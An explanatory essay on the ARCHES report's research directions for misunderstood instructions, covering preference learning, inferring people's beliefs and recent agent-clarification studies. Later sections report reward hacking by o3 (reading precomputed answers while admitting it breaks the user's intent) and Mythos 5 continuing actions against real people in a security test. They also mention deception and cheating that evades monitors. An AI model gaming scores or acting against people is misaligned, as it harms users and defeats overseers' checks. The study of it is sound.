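# Preference learning, belief inference and cognitive models in the ARCHES report as remedies for misunderstood instructions

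## What ARCHES says about instructions that an AI misunderstands

A person who gives an AI system a task can leave something out or believe something false when describing it, and the system then acts on the words it received instead of on what the person wanted. Three fields of research are relevant to this failure. Preference learning is research on systems that learn to behave in accordance with someone else's preferences. Human belief inference is the attempt to work out what a person believes. Human cognitive models describe, in mathematics or code, how people attend, remember, plan and decide. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) lists these fields as Directions 6, 7 and 8 of twenty-nine.

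Andrew Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley at the time, and David Krueger at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They aimed to show how technical research could lower the risk that AI causes human extinction. They did not argue that extinction is likely, and they did not rank the research directions by priority. For each direction, they explained why the work might help, cited existing research to build on, and described how the same work could do harm.

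Their basic notion is delegation: some humans want something done and hand responsibility for it to one or more AI systems. The word keeps the humans in the role of agents, so that no argument depends on a machine having a point of view. Critch and Krueger sort cases by the number of people and then the number of systems. Directions 6 to 8 belong to "single/single" delegation, with one human stakeholder and one system. (The stakeholder may also be an institution, if it is united enough to model as one person.)

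Successful delegation to an AI system depends on three human capabilities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how the system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do. Control is the ability to stay in charge of a situation or take charge again, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed, for example by shutting the system down. Instruction includes typed commands, the developers' code, recorded data about human history, and people's interactions with the system during training. For it to succeed, the person must know what to put into which channel, and the input must change the system's behaviour as intended. Critch and Krueger expect instructions to fail from time to time no matter what anyone does.

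### From a misunderstanding to a catastrophe

Most misunderstood instructions do little harm, but Critch and Krueger are concerned with the case that would be catastrophic for humanity. To describe it, they call an AI system *prepotent* if its deployment would transform humanity's habitat at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and if no group of people, even a unanimous one, could stop or reverse the change. Such a system need not surpass people at everything. It might be enough for it to outdo the world's scientists and engineers combined, copy itself faster than anyone can respond, or persuade nations to give up their resources.

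ARCHES calls a prepotent system misaligned when humanity cannot survive its deployment. This is a very low standard for alignment, since a system could ignore nearly everything people want and still meet it, provided they lived. Critch and Krueger think that a prepotent system built without any care for safety would probably still fail, because people, unlike machines, need air, water, warmth and food within narrow limits.

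ARCHES then classifies the ways a misaligned prepotent AI system might come into use, based on its developers' role. In uncoordinated development (Type 1a), no single team was mainly responsible. In unrecognized prepotence (1b), a team was responsible but did not realise that the system was or would become prepotent. In unrecognized misalignment (1c), the team knew this but missed the misalignment. The other two types are deployment against the developers' will (1d) and deployment by choice (1e). Four social conditions make these outcomes more likely: races between developers, the economic displacement of humans, human enfeeblement, and a public debate too impaired to deal with the risk.

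A misunderstood instruction leads to Type 1c if the system is prepotent, the difference between what its developers meant and what it pursues is fatal, and nobody notices the difference in time. Type 1c also covers a system that understands its instructions perfectly but pursues something else, and Critch and Krueger name deception by the system as an important way misalignment can go unnoticed.

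### What the CEO leaves unsaid

ARCHES illustrates the misunderstanding with the example of a CEO who asks an employee to help increase the company's profits. She assumes that he will not conspire to have her fired and replaced by someone more effective, though that might well raise profits, and that he will not hack a competitor's bank account. Her preferences are much more complex than her request, and she cannot easily fix the request by adding exceptions, because the things she hopes he will not do are innumerable. The employee has to fill the gap from social context, using some judgement of his own.

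Preference learning has to balance literal obedience against independent judgement, and the difficult part is deciding how much judgement to allow. Critch and Krueger illustrate this with a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent factory system receives the command to make as many paperclips as possible this year. Its owners hope that it will not fill a sphere two light-years across with paperclips, but if it makes none, they will tend to replace it with a system that does.

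ARCHES quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. Wiener warned that if a machine acts too fast for anyone to interrupt it, its owners had better check beforehand that they have given it the aim they actually have and not "a colorful imitation of it".

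### Three directions and one direct link

Direction 6, preference learning, is the task of ensuring that an AI system can learn to follow someone else's preferences, such as its user's. The system keeps revising a model of what the person wants, whereas a simpler design would maximise a score that its makers fixed in advance.

Direction 7, human belief inference, concerns systems that can infer what people believe about the facts. For example, a doctor may prescribe penicillin without knowing that her patient is allergic to it. An assistant who assumes the doctor's beliefs are correct may conclude that she means harm.

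Direction 8, human cognitive models, covers other features of the mind, including attention, memory and planning. An assistant who guesses that his boss skipped the last line of a long email is using an informal cognitive model.

It would be easy to read these as three remedies for one disease, and ARCHES does not quite support that. It contains no table that matches failures to remedies, and the links that Critch and Krueger do draw are uneven. Only preference learning gets a motivation that runs directly to lower extinction risk, and there they name unrecognized misalignment as its main target. For belief inference and cognitive models they give "instrumental" motivations, meaning that the work is useful because other directions need it. Both serve the same four:

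- preference learning;
- AI-assisted deliberation, in which a system helps people to think a decision through, including the decision whether another AI system is safe;
- deference to humans, where the system needs some idea of whether the person is likely to be right, or can react quickly enough to take over a car;
- the settling of disagreements between people about what a shared system should do.

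ARCHES mentions unrecognized misalignment by name when discussing Directions 7 and 8, but only as a danger that these directions might increase. A system that models people well can also deceive them, and developers could use published models of human thinking to game safety tests. Any help the two directions offer with misunderstood instructions comes mostly through preference learning.

### The behaviour equation

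The connection between the three comes down to one equation. Write *p* for a person's preferences and *b* for the person's behaviour, speech included. Critch and Krueger let *B* stand for the mapping from one to the other:

*B*(*p*) = *b*

An observer sees *b* and has to infer which preferences would have produced it through the mapping *B*. Beliefs, planning, attention, memory, language production and even motor control all help to determine *B*. The observer can see neither *B* nor *p*, and so has to assume something about *B*.

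Suppose a driver wants to get home quickly but takes the long road because she wrongly believes the short one is closed. A system watching her assumes a *B* on which drivers always know the state of the roads. On that assumption, a driver who wanted speed would have taken the short road, so the system can only conclude that she likes the long one, perhaps for the view. This conclusion is false even though the observation was accurate and the inversion was valid, and watching her take the same road on more evenings would only make the system surer of it. Critch and Krueger make the general point that if a model has no room for mistaken beliefs, a person who fails at a task because of one will look like a person who wanted to fail.

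The correct *B* would not reveal her preference either. Given what she believes, she would take the long road whether she wanted speed or scenery, so the equation has two solutions and her driving is not enough to determine which is right. But the system would now detect this ambiguity and could ask her. This fits the modest claim in ARCHES that better models of human thinking would narrow the uncertainty about *B* and thereby about *p*.

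Work on this problem often uses three technical terms. A *reward function* assigns each outcome or action a number for how much someone wants it, and is a common mathematical form for *p*. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, which amounts to solving the equation for *p* under some assumption about *B*. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) models step-by-step choice by an agent that cannot see the whole state of the world. Researchers may treat the AI system as the agent and the person's preferences as part of what it cannot see, or they may treat the person as the agent and try to infer the beliefs and wants that explain what the person did.

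### What success could bring with it

Critch and Krueger give four warnings about single/single solutions in general. One is that if rival institutions are building nearly prepotent systems, a good method for making a system serve its owner may make each institution more willing to deploy, which worsens the race. Another is that consumers who hand over enough mental and physical work to AI systems may lose the abilities they no longer use.

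A method that works only on weaker systems may also create a false sense of security about stronger ones, and so cause the unrecognized misalignment it was meant to remedy. ARCHES gives the example of the advice to turn off a malfunctioning machine. This works for simple machines, but it fails if a society depends on the system to distribute its food, or if the system acts to prevent the shutdown.

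ARCHES also warns about premature proliferation. A method that lets one person delegate safely to one powerful system will soon spread, because outsiders will want a share in the system and its makers will want to sell copies. Many systems will then serve many people, and their interactions could destabilise society in ways that no one has studied. For this reason, Critch and Krueger separate the benefits of research from those of deployment. Knowledge about one person and one system helps researchers understand the case with many of each, but releasing the systems before anyone understands that case can do damage.

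### Critch's low score for preference learning

Five months later, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored ten areas of research for their helpfulness to existential safety. Preference learning got 1 out of 10, tied for lowest with robustness to changing conditions. Interpretability, the study of how to make a system's reasoning understandable to people, got 8. Critch also rated the neglect of preference learning at 5 out of 10 in 2015 and 1 in 2020, and forecast 0 for 2030. Neglect here measures how far technical progress falls short of what he thinks necessary, regardless of how much excitement surrounds a topic, so he expected the technical work to be adequate by 2030. He called all the scores entirely subjective.

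Critch's reasons largely concern commercial incentives. Advertisers have always needed to know what people want, and he expects preference learning to be used mainly to model consumers just well enough to sell them products or win their clicks. Companies will fund that work whether or not people worried about extinction contribute. Progress in preference learning also brings powerful systems into use sooner, which leaves less time to agree on treaties about them. He still gave the area 4 out of 10 for educational value, because a machine meant to respect people's preferences, including their preference to go on existing, will probably need those preferences in a form it can act on.

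The low score does not apply straightforwardly to Directions 7 and 8. Critch classed a paper on inferring people's beliefs from their behaviour as human-robot interaction, an area he scored at 6 because it makes researchers think about real people. He classed a paper on learning human biases, which is close to cognitive modelling, as preference learning.

Other researchers objected in the comments. Paul Christiano, who works on alignment, pointed to a direct benefit: developers who can better control what their systems are trying to do will release fewer systems that competently do what nobody wants. He also questioned the assumption behind Critch's remarks on robustness that companies release a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level. If companies instead weigh reliability against other qualities, he argued, better methods lead to better systems as well as earlier releases. Critch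 replied that he considered reliability very nearly the only factor in release decisions. In the same replies, from about 2021, he assigned the largest share of his probability of existential failure to problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. He wanted systems that fit into society by being transparent and legibly fair, and did not think making them even more faithful to their users would achieve this.

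Critch values research that prepares for the demands governments will one day make of AI companies, and Rohin Shah, who wrote a weekly newsletter on alignment research, argued that some preference learning research does this. Shah expected those demands to use vague terms such as "fair". Someone then has to work out which behaviours satisfy the term and turn that into a training signal, and several of the papers Critch had classed as preference learning are about how to do so. Shah also disagreed with Critch about how the risks rank. He agreed that commercial incentives are strong, and put the chance of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment (systems not trying to do what people want) at 10% if people concerned with the long-term future did nothing extra. But he was much more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would handle the problems of many systems and many stakeholders.

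Critch's co-author, Krueger, also disagreed with him, writing in a discussion of Shah's Alignment Newsletter that he did not expect economic incentives to solve single/single delegation "well-enough, soon enough". The definition of Type 1c, unrecognized misalignment, lends his view some support, because it covers misalignment that even the developers missed before it took effect. Customers punish the misunderstandings they notice, so commercial pressure could make systems very good at understanding people in everyday use and still leave that kind of error in place.

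## Working out what a person wants from an instruction

A system like the paperclip factory that Critch and Krueger discuss has to balance literal obedience against independent judgement. The usual way to find that balance is to treat it as a decision under uncertainty.

Writing down a better goal in advance is the obvious alternative, but it can fail too, as two examples from Critch and Krueger show. A cleaning robot rewarded for the dirt it picks up can get more reward by spilling the dirt and picking it up again. In a boat-racing game, a system trained to maximise its score drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. In both cases the reward only approximated what the developers wanted, and the design did not allow for the difference.

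### Weighing the candidates

A system that does allow for it starts with a list of things the person might want and a probability for each, called the prior. For each candidate, it estimates the likelihood that someone who wanted that would say or do what this person did. It then multiplies the prior by this likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives the posterior, the system's updated view of what the person wants. The system can then act on the most likely reading, choose an action that would be acceptable on every reading, or ask the person.

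The likelihood needs an assumption about how people turn preferences into behaviour, which is the *B* of the behaviour equation. Researchers most often assume that people are *noisily rational*. Such people usually choose what they value most, but they make mistakes, especially when the options are close. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use a version of the standard rule, which makes the probability of a choice proportional to the exponential of its value:

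P(*a*) = exp(β*v*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*v*(*a*′))

Here *v*(*a*) is what option *a* is worth to the person, the sum runs over all the options, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at a very high β the person almost always takes the best option. With β = 1, the person picks the better of two options 88% of the time if it is worth 2 points more, and 62% of the time if the difference is half a point. The rule is called Boltzmann rationality, or the Bradley–Terry model when there are just two options.

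The noise matters because a system that assumed perfect choice would give zero likelihood to any preference that did not fit the person's observed choices. A single slip would then permanently rule out her true preference.

In this set-up, the person acts and the system only watches. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, both act, and both are scored by the person's reward function, which only she knows. It is also common knowledge that the system is trying to learn her aim and serve it, meaning that she knows this, the system has the information that she knows it, and so on. She may therefore do better to spend extra time showing the system what she wants, for instance by pointing at a file she could have moved faster herself. The system has a reason to ask questions and accept corrections, because her reactions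 are evidence about the score it is trying to raise.

### Cleaning up a folder

Suppose someone tells an AI assistant to "clean up the folder". She may want it to delete only the temporary files, or every unused file. The assistant's prior is 0.8 for the narrow wish and 0.2 for the broad one. Someone with the narrow wish would often have mentioned temporary files, so the chance that she would use this vague wording is 0.3, compared with 0.6 for someone with the broad wish. Multiplying each prior by the chance of the wording gives 0.24 and 0.12, which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3. The narrow wish is still more likely, but the wording has doubled the odds of the broad one.

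The assistant's best action also depends on the stakes. Deleting a file she needed is far worse than leaving some clutter, and asking a question takes a moment of her attention, counted here as a loss of 1 point.

| Action | Value if she wants only temporary files deleted | Value if she wants all unused files deleted | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files | 8 | 4 | 6.7 |
| Delete all unused files | −100 | 10 | −63.3 |
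| Ask, then do as she says | 7 | 9 | 7.7 |

Asking is the best option here, and would remain so as long as it lowered the score by less than 2 points. If she were too busy to answer, the assistant should delete only the temporary files, unless it was at least about 95% sure that she wanted everything unused deleted. So how much a system should rely on its own judgement depends on how sure it is and how much damage a wrong guess would do.

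The result depends on the accuracy of the numbers, and the likelihoods are especially risky because they are assumptions about *B*. Suppose the assistant assumed that people who want only temporary files deleted nearly always say so, and set the chance that they would use the vague wording at 0.001 instead of 0.3. It would then be over 99% sure of the broad wish, and deleting every unused file would score higher (9.3) than asking (9.0).

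The list of candidates may also leave out what she wanted. If she wanted the files sorted into subfolders, both candidates are wrong, yet their posterior probabilities still add up to one. Critch and Krueger have a similar worry that present methods may not capture preferences in enough detail to direct a prepotent or nearly prepotent system safely. As a stopgap, they suggest rules of thumb, such as keeping side effects small and not pushing any goal to extremes, which would favor a compromise like deleting only the temporary files.

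When several questions are possible, the system can also choose one by calculating how much each would reduce its uncertainty on average. Merker and colleagues, at MIT, did this for a robot arm that learns from demonstrations. A person showing it how to carry a mug of coffee may keep the mug well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a bystander. The robot detects that the demonstrations were unreliable about the bystander, discards what it had inferred from them about this, and shows the person two paths that differ only in how close they come to the bystander. In simulation, this beat the standard method of choosing questions by up to 30.8%, and the advantage appeared when the robot could ask only a few.

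### From human ratings to written guidance

Preference learning became standard for language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips from Atari games and robot simulations, asked which clip was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers using the Bradley–Terry model. They then trained a system to score well on that function. OpenAI later applied the method to writing summaries and, with InstructGPT in 2022, to following instructions in general. Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT followed later that year, and other developers adopted the method.

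Unlike the folder calculation, RLHF pools the judgements of many raters (who may be mistaken about what they are rating) and does its inference before release, so the finished model has no explicit list of what a particular user might mean. It also learns little about when to ask. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, argue that developers mainly train language models to answer questions and give them little guidance on when asking one would help.

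Developers now supplement the ratings with written guidance. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution, published in January 2026, that tells them to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, and someone who asks for an essay to flow better probably does not want its content changed.

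When OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October, it argued in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models have to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and use good judgement in situations the instructions do not address. A new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. This gap matters because in difficult cases the model has to estimate the probabilities and the stakes itself.

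### How often agents guess, and how often they ask

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the company Scale AI measured how well agents cope when an instruction leaves something out. They took tasks that agents already did reasonably well, deleted one or two pieces of information from the instructions, and ran the tasks again. They made 285 such variants of office work, software repair and tool-use tasks, and tested five models from late 2025. The agents could question a simulated user, a language model that had the deleted text and answered only questions about it.

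The models differed widely in how often they asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts at the tool-use tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked in software repair. Claude Opus 4.5 solved every tool-use task within three attempts when the instructions were complete. When information was missing, it solved 47% if it could not ask and 78% if it could, so asking recovered a little over half of the loss.

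Pu and colleagues also varied how burdensome questions would seem. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one condition that its user was waiting to answer, and in another that the user was a busy executive. Over 300 attempts, the model asked 266 questions in the first condition and improved its partial-credit score by 25.6 points. In the second, it asked 124 questions and improved its score by 16.7 points. The folder calculation also implies that a model should ask less when questions burden the user more.

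Which information is missing matters a great deal. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete, and in each of the others the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. The study ran five newer models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and the GLM series, in four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with context and manages its use of tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the intended task and kept to the intended constraints, including any that the instructions left out. Nobody answered the agents' questions during the runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by substituting the results that the same agent got with complete instructions.

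| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the constraints were missing, agents finished slightly more tasks than with complete instructions, and every finished run broke a rule. These users are in the same position as the CEO in ARCHES, who cannot list everything her employee must not do, so there is a case for failing an agent that breaks a rule nobody told it. Some of these rules may have been impossible to guess, but an agent can still ask.

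The agents seldom asked for clarification. In three of the harnesses they asked in about a tenth of the runs with incomplete instructions, and in the fourth, NullClaw, in 26.6%. The estimates suggest that their questions would have helped a lot with missing goals but hardly at all with missing constraints. This is probably because an agent gets stuck without a goal but can carry on without a prohibition, as when an assistant deletes every unused file and believes it has done the job.

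Training can make models better at asking for clarification. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) worked with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on questions about financial tables. Some questions were ambiguous, for example because they did not specify the year. When the prompt let the model choose whether to ask, it requested clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones, so a request was not a useful sign that a question was ambiguous.

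Li and colleagues then rewarded the model for asking about ambiguous questions, and penalised it for asking about clear ones or failing to ask about ambiguous ones. They added a reward that grew with how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer. After this training, the model asked about 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. Its answers scored 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match, up from 0.58 after ordinary fine-tuning. But only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so at those rates roughly three in five of its requests for clarification would still be unnecessary.

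Deng and colleagues trained a separate model to question the user on an agent's behalf, in simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. They rewarded the model for how much the user's answer raised the probability it gave to the user's true goal, using the belief update from the folder example as a training signal. The trained model raised agents' success rate by 3.7% on average and added only 0.3 steps per task. In one comparison, the untrained model intervened 4.2 times per task and slightly lowered the agent's success rate, while the trained one intervened 1.3 times and raised it.

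### When the system did understand

All this work assumes that a system did the wrong thing because it misunderstood what the person wanted. Researchers can check this either by asking the system what the person wanted or by stating the wish outright and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Missing information seems to explain the broken constraints in AM-Bench, since agents kept to the same constraints in nearly 99% of runs when the instructions included them.

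METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied a different kind of failure called *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program. Its code looked up the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed. When METR asked the model whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, adding instructions to solve the problem as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect. Even when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts.

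METR contrasts this with the boat-racing system, which had no general knowledge of what a race is and so could not have recognised that it was cheating. However, on some tasks o3 consistently answered that its cheating was what the user wanted, and METR acknowledges that models may treat such tests as games in which unconventional solutions are fair. Models also cheated in only 0.7% of runs on METR's largest set of tasks.

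A more serious case came in July 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to act against uninvolved real people during a security test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI (2026) reported that no harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation with increasing evidence that the people were real and outside the test. As the evidence grew, the model more often answered, when asked directly, that continuing would harm real people. But when the researchers let it carry on with the task instead, it continued just as often however strong the evidence was. Six of the seven models they compared showed a similar gap between answers and actions.

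It is harder to tell whether Mythos 5 "understood" than whether o3 did. During the task, Mythos 5's reasoning often included the claim, made on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It gave the correct conclusion when questioned directly, but this conclusion did not guide its actions. An explicit prohibition reduced how often the model went ahead, from every replay with the evidence alone to 3 of 25.

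Both groups look to training for an explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. METR points out that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, including cheating, and that METR's test tasks probably resemble this kind of training more than RLHF. Training models to follow people's intentions in more varied settings might be enough to stop the cheating. But METR warns that penalising the cheating a monitor catches may also teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

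## Allowing for what the person believes

Every candidate in the folder example assumed that the user knew what was in her folder. In ARCHES, a doctor named Alice prescribes penicillin to her patient Charlie without knowing that he is allergic to it. Her intern Bob knows about the allergy. If Bob assumed that Alice had the facts right, he could conclude only that she meant to harm Charlie or that the allergy had since gone. Critch and Krueger think Bob should instead infer that she does not know about the allergy, and ask whether she has taken it into account.

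An AI assistant in Bob's position could use the same update as in the folder example, with each candidate pairing a wish with a belief. Suppose it starts with the priors below, and that a well-meaning doctor who knows of a current allergy prescribes penicillin only by a slip, one time in a thousand.

| Alice's belief and wish | Prior | Chance that she prescribes penicillin | Posterior | Posterior if the assistant assumes she is never mistaken |
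|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the allergy, wants to help | 0.10 | 0.5 | 65% | – |
| Knows that the allergy has gone, wants to help | 0.05 | 0.5 | 33% | 93% |
| Knows of the allergy, wants to harm | 0.001 | 0.9 | 1% | 3% |
| Knows of the allergy, wants to help | 0.849 | 0.001 | 1% | 3% |

An assistant that considers all four candidates is 65% sure that Alice does not know about the allergy, so it asks. If it instead assumes that she is never mistaken, it rules out the candidate in the first row. From the same prescription, it is then 93% sure that the allergy has gone, so it stays silent and Charlie gets the drug.

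A new test showing that Charlie is still allergic would rule out the second row. The assistant without the first row would then put malice at 51% and a slip at 49%, so it would now treat Alice's mistake as something she probably wanted. The assistant that allows for ignorance would become 97% sure that she is unaware.

### Inferring beliefs and goals together

The general method is to score pairs of goals and beliefs by how well each pair explains what the person did. For a goal *g*, a belief *b* and a series of actions *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on:

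P(*g*, *b* | actions) ∝ P(*g*) P(*b*) × P(*a*₁ | *g*, *b*) × P(*a*₂ | *g*, *b*) × …

If the person learns things along the way, *b* has to change from step to step, and the person is modeled as the agent in a POMDP. Critch and Krueger call this kind of inference "POMDP inversion" and cite a little evidence that people understand one another this way.

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) added to that evidence in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*. They showed 100 people animations of a player crossing a maze to reach one of four gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and keys were hidden in boxes. The viewers judged which gem the player wanted and what the player believed was in each box. In one maze, the player picks up a red key, which only the circular gem requires, and then walks past box 1. That gem also requires a blue key, so the player evidently does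 not believe that box 1 contains one.

A program that inferred goals and beliefs jointly gave answers that correlated with the viewers' at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs. A simpler program ignored detours for keys and assumed that players always move closer to their gem, and its correlations never exceeded 0.19. But the players in this experiment always knew where the keys were, so the viewers had to work out what someone else knew, which is easier than detecting that someone is wrong.

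False beliefs add many more candidates, and several may fit the same behaviour, as with the driver who takes the long road home.

### Learning how a player thinks the game works

One way to separate beliefs from goals is to watch people while they pursue a goal that the system already knows. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, did this for beliefs about how actions affect the world. They assumed that people are noisily rational, and wrote the value of taking action *a* in state *s* as

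*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*V*(*s*′)], with *s*′ drawn from *T*

*R* is the reward for the step, *V* is the value of the next state *s*′, γ is a discount on later rewards, and *T* is the person's own model of what each action leads to. Standard inverse reinforcement learning sets *T* to the real physics and searches for *R*. Reddy and colleagues started with tasks where they knew *R* and searched for the *T* that made the person's actions most likely.

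They could then use *T* on tasks with unknown goals. In a simulated grid, they scrambled the meaning of the user's buttons, so that "left" might move her down. The standard method failed to learn what such a user wanted, but it learned accurate rewards once it used the inferred *T*. A rival method that tried to learn the rewards and the beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the method that used the inferred *T*.

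A single known task is not enough. If the person is always heading for the same target, a useless *T* in which every button leads straight there explains anything she does. Several tasks with different targets rule this out, because one set of beliefs must then explain her actions in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried a prior that keeps *T* close to reality by assuming that the person expects an outcome that some available action really could produce. This prior helped when the person's confusion was the same everywhere, but had mixed effects when it varied from place to place.

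Their test with real people used Lunar Lander, a game where the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Nine landing sites provided nine tasks. Twelve people each played 45 rounds alone and 45 with assistance. They often crashed when playing alone, as though they underestimated gravity, and the method inferred that they expected a slower game. During assisted play, the program inferred where the player expected each thruster to take the craft and chose the action that would actually take it there.

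With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also switched between thrusters more often, making 84 actions a minute instead of 18.

The study is weaker evidence that the program discovered what the players believed. Nobody could check the inferred beliefs directly. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which would help anyone with slow reactions, whatever they believed. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead know the true physics but find it too hard to plan with. The method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed, and its models of continuous physics had at most seven adjustable numbers, whereas a doctor has far more varied beliefs about her patients and revises them.

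### Raters who are mistaken about the system

In RLHF, a system learns from people's ratings, and raters can be wrong about what they are rating. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. RLHF attributes the approval to what the hand actually did, so the hand learns to hover in front of the ball.

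Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose attributing the approval to what the evaluator believed the hand did. They describe behaviour by its features, such as "the ball was grasped", and assume that the evaluator gives each feature *i* a value *R*ᵢ. If λᵢ is how far the feature is really present and εᵢ is how far she believes it is, then

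true worth = Σ λᵢ*R*ᵢ  and  rating = Σ εᵢ*R*ᵢ

With an accurate model of her beliefs, a learner can work out *R* from her ratings and use it to calculate what the hand's behavior is actually worth. If she gives the hovering hand 10 points because she is certain that it grasped the ball, grasping is worth 10 points and hovering, which involves no grasp, is worth 0.

Even perfect knowledge of her beliefs may leave some ambiguity about what she values. Suppose she also cares whether the ball is damaged, and in every video she believes that a grasped ball is undamaged. Her ratings then reveal only the sum of the values she places on the ball being grasped and on it being undamaged. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs across the videos vary enough to span every combination of features that can occur.

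Nobody can write down an evaluator's beliefs exactly, so they also prove that a broader model is enough if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model allows and has no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from a large pretrained AI model, whose internal concepts may translate into human ones. They leave testing this idea to later work.

Collecting more preference data may not correct the errors caused by an inaccurate model of a person's beliefs. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that has to estimate hidden facts, which may include a user's beliefs, before it interprets her preferences. Under fairly strict conditions, the paper bounds the error in the learned rewards. One part of the bound shrinks as people supply more comparisons, but another part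 depends on how wrong the learner's model is and remains even with more comparisons.

Raters may also misjudge what the system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who expects flawless driving prefers the cliff road. If the car trained on her preference makes mistakes, it may take that road and drive off the cliff.

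Dandekar and colleagues compare the rater's estimate of an action's long-run value with the estimate that would lead to the best trained system. They prove that if the two differ by at most δ, training loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected return. When γ is 0.9, this limit is ten times δ. The proof covers a simple case in which the ratings are noiseless and the system follows all of them.

They then simulated an agent that crosses a grid with cliffs and moves at random some of the time. Ratings that assumed the right amount of randomness usually gave the best results. When the agent moved at random half the time, these ratings gave an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for ratings that assumed perfect control. But when it moved at random 10% of the time, assuming perfect control gave the better result (3.11 against 1.47).

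To test whether real raters behave like this, the researchers showed people a video of a self-driving car either driving well or crashing, then asked them to choose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips. After attention checks, 46 people remained in each group. Those who saw the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who saw good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video.

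Lang and Forré would leave the rater's mistake in place and correct for it afterwards, whereas Dandekar and colleagues would correct the mistake itself by showing raters representative examples of the system's current behaviour. This is much easier and requires no model of anyone's mind. But it works only while people can judge the behaviour they see, and Lang and Forré are concerned with systems whose behaviour people can no longer fully evaluate.

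### Whether language models notice a false belief

Psychologists test for an understanding of false belief with a story. Someone puts an object in a blue box, and it ends up in a red box while she is away. Where does she think it is? In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave the blue box a probability of about 100% in every condition, while the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini gave it 12–35%. Models that reason before they answer often consider the other person's perspective without being prompted, according to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026).

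Success on such stories is a poor guide to how models treat their own users. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that leading models match people on many of these tests, but that small changes in format can disrupt their performance and that a model may predict someone's belief correctly without acting on that prediction.

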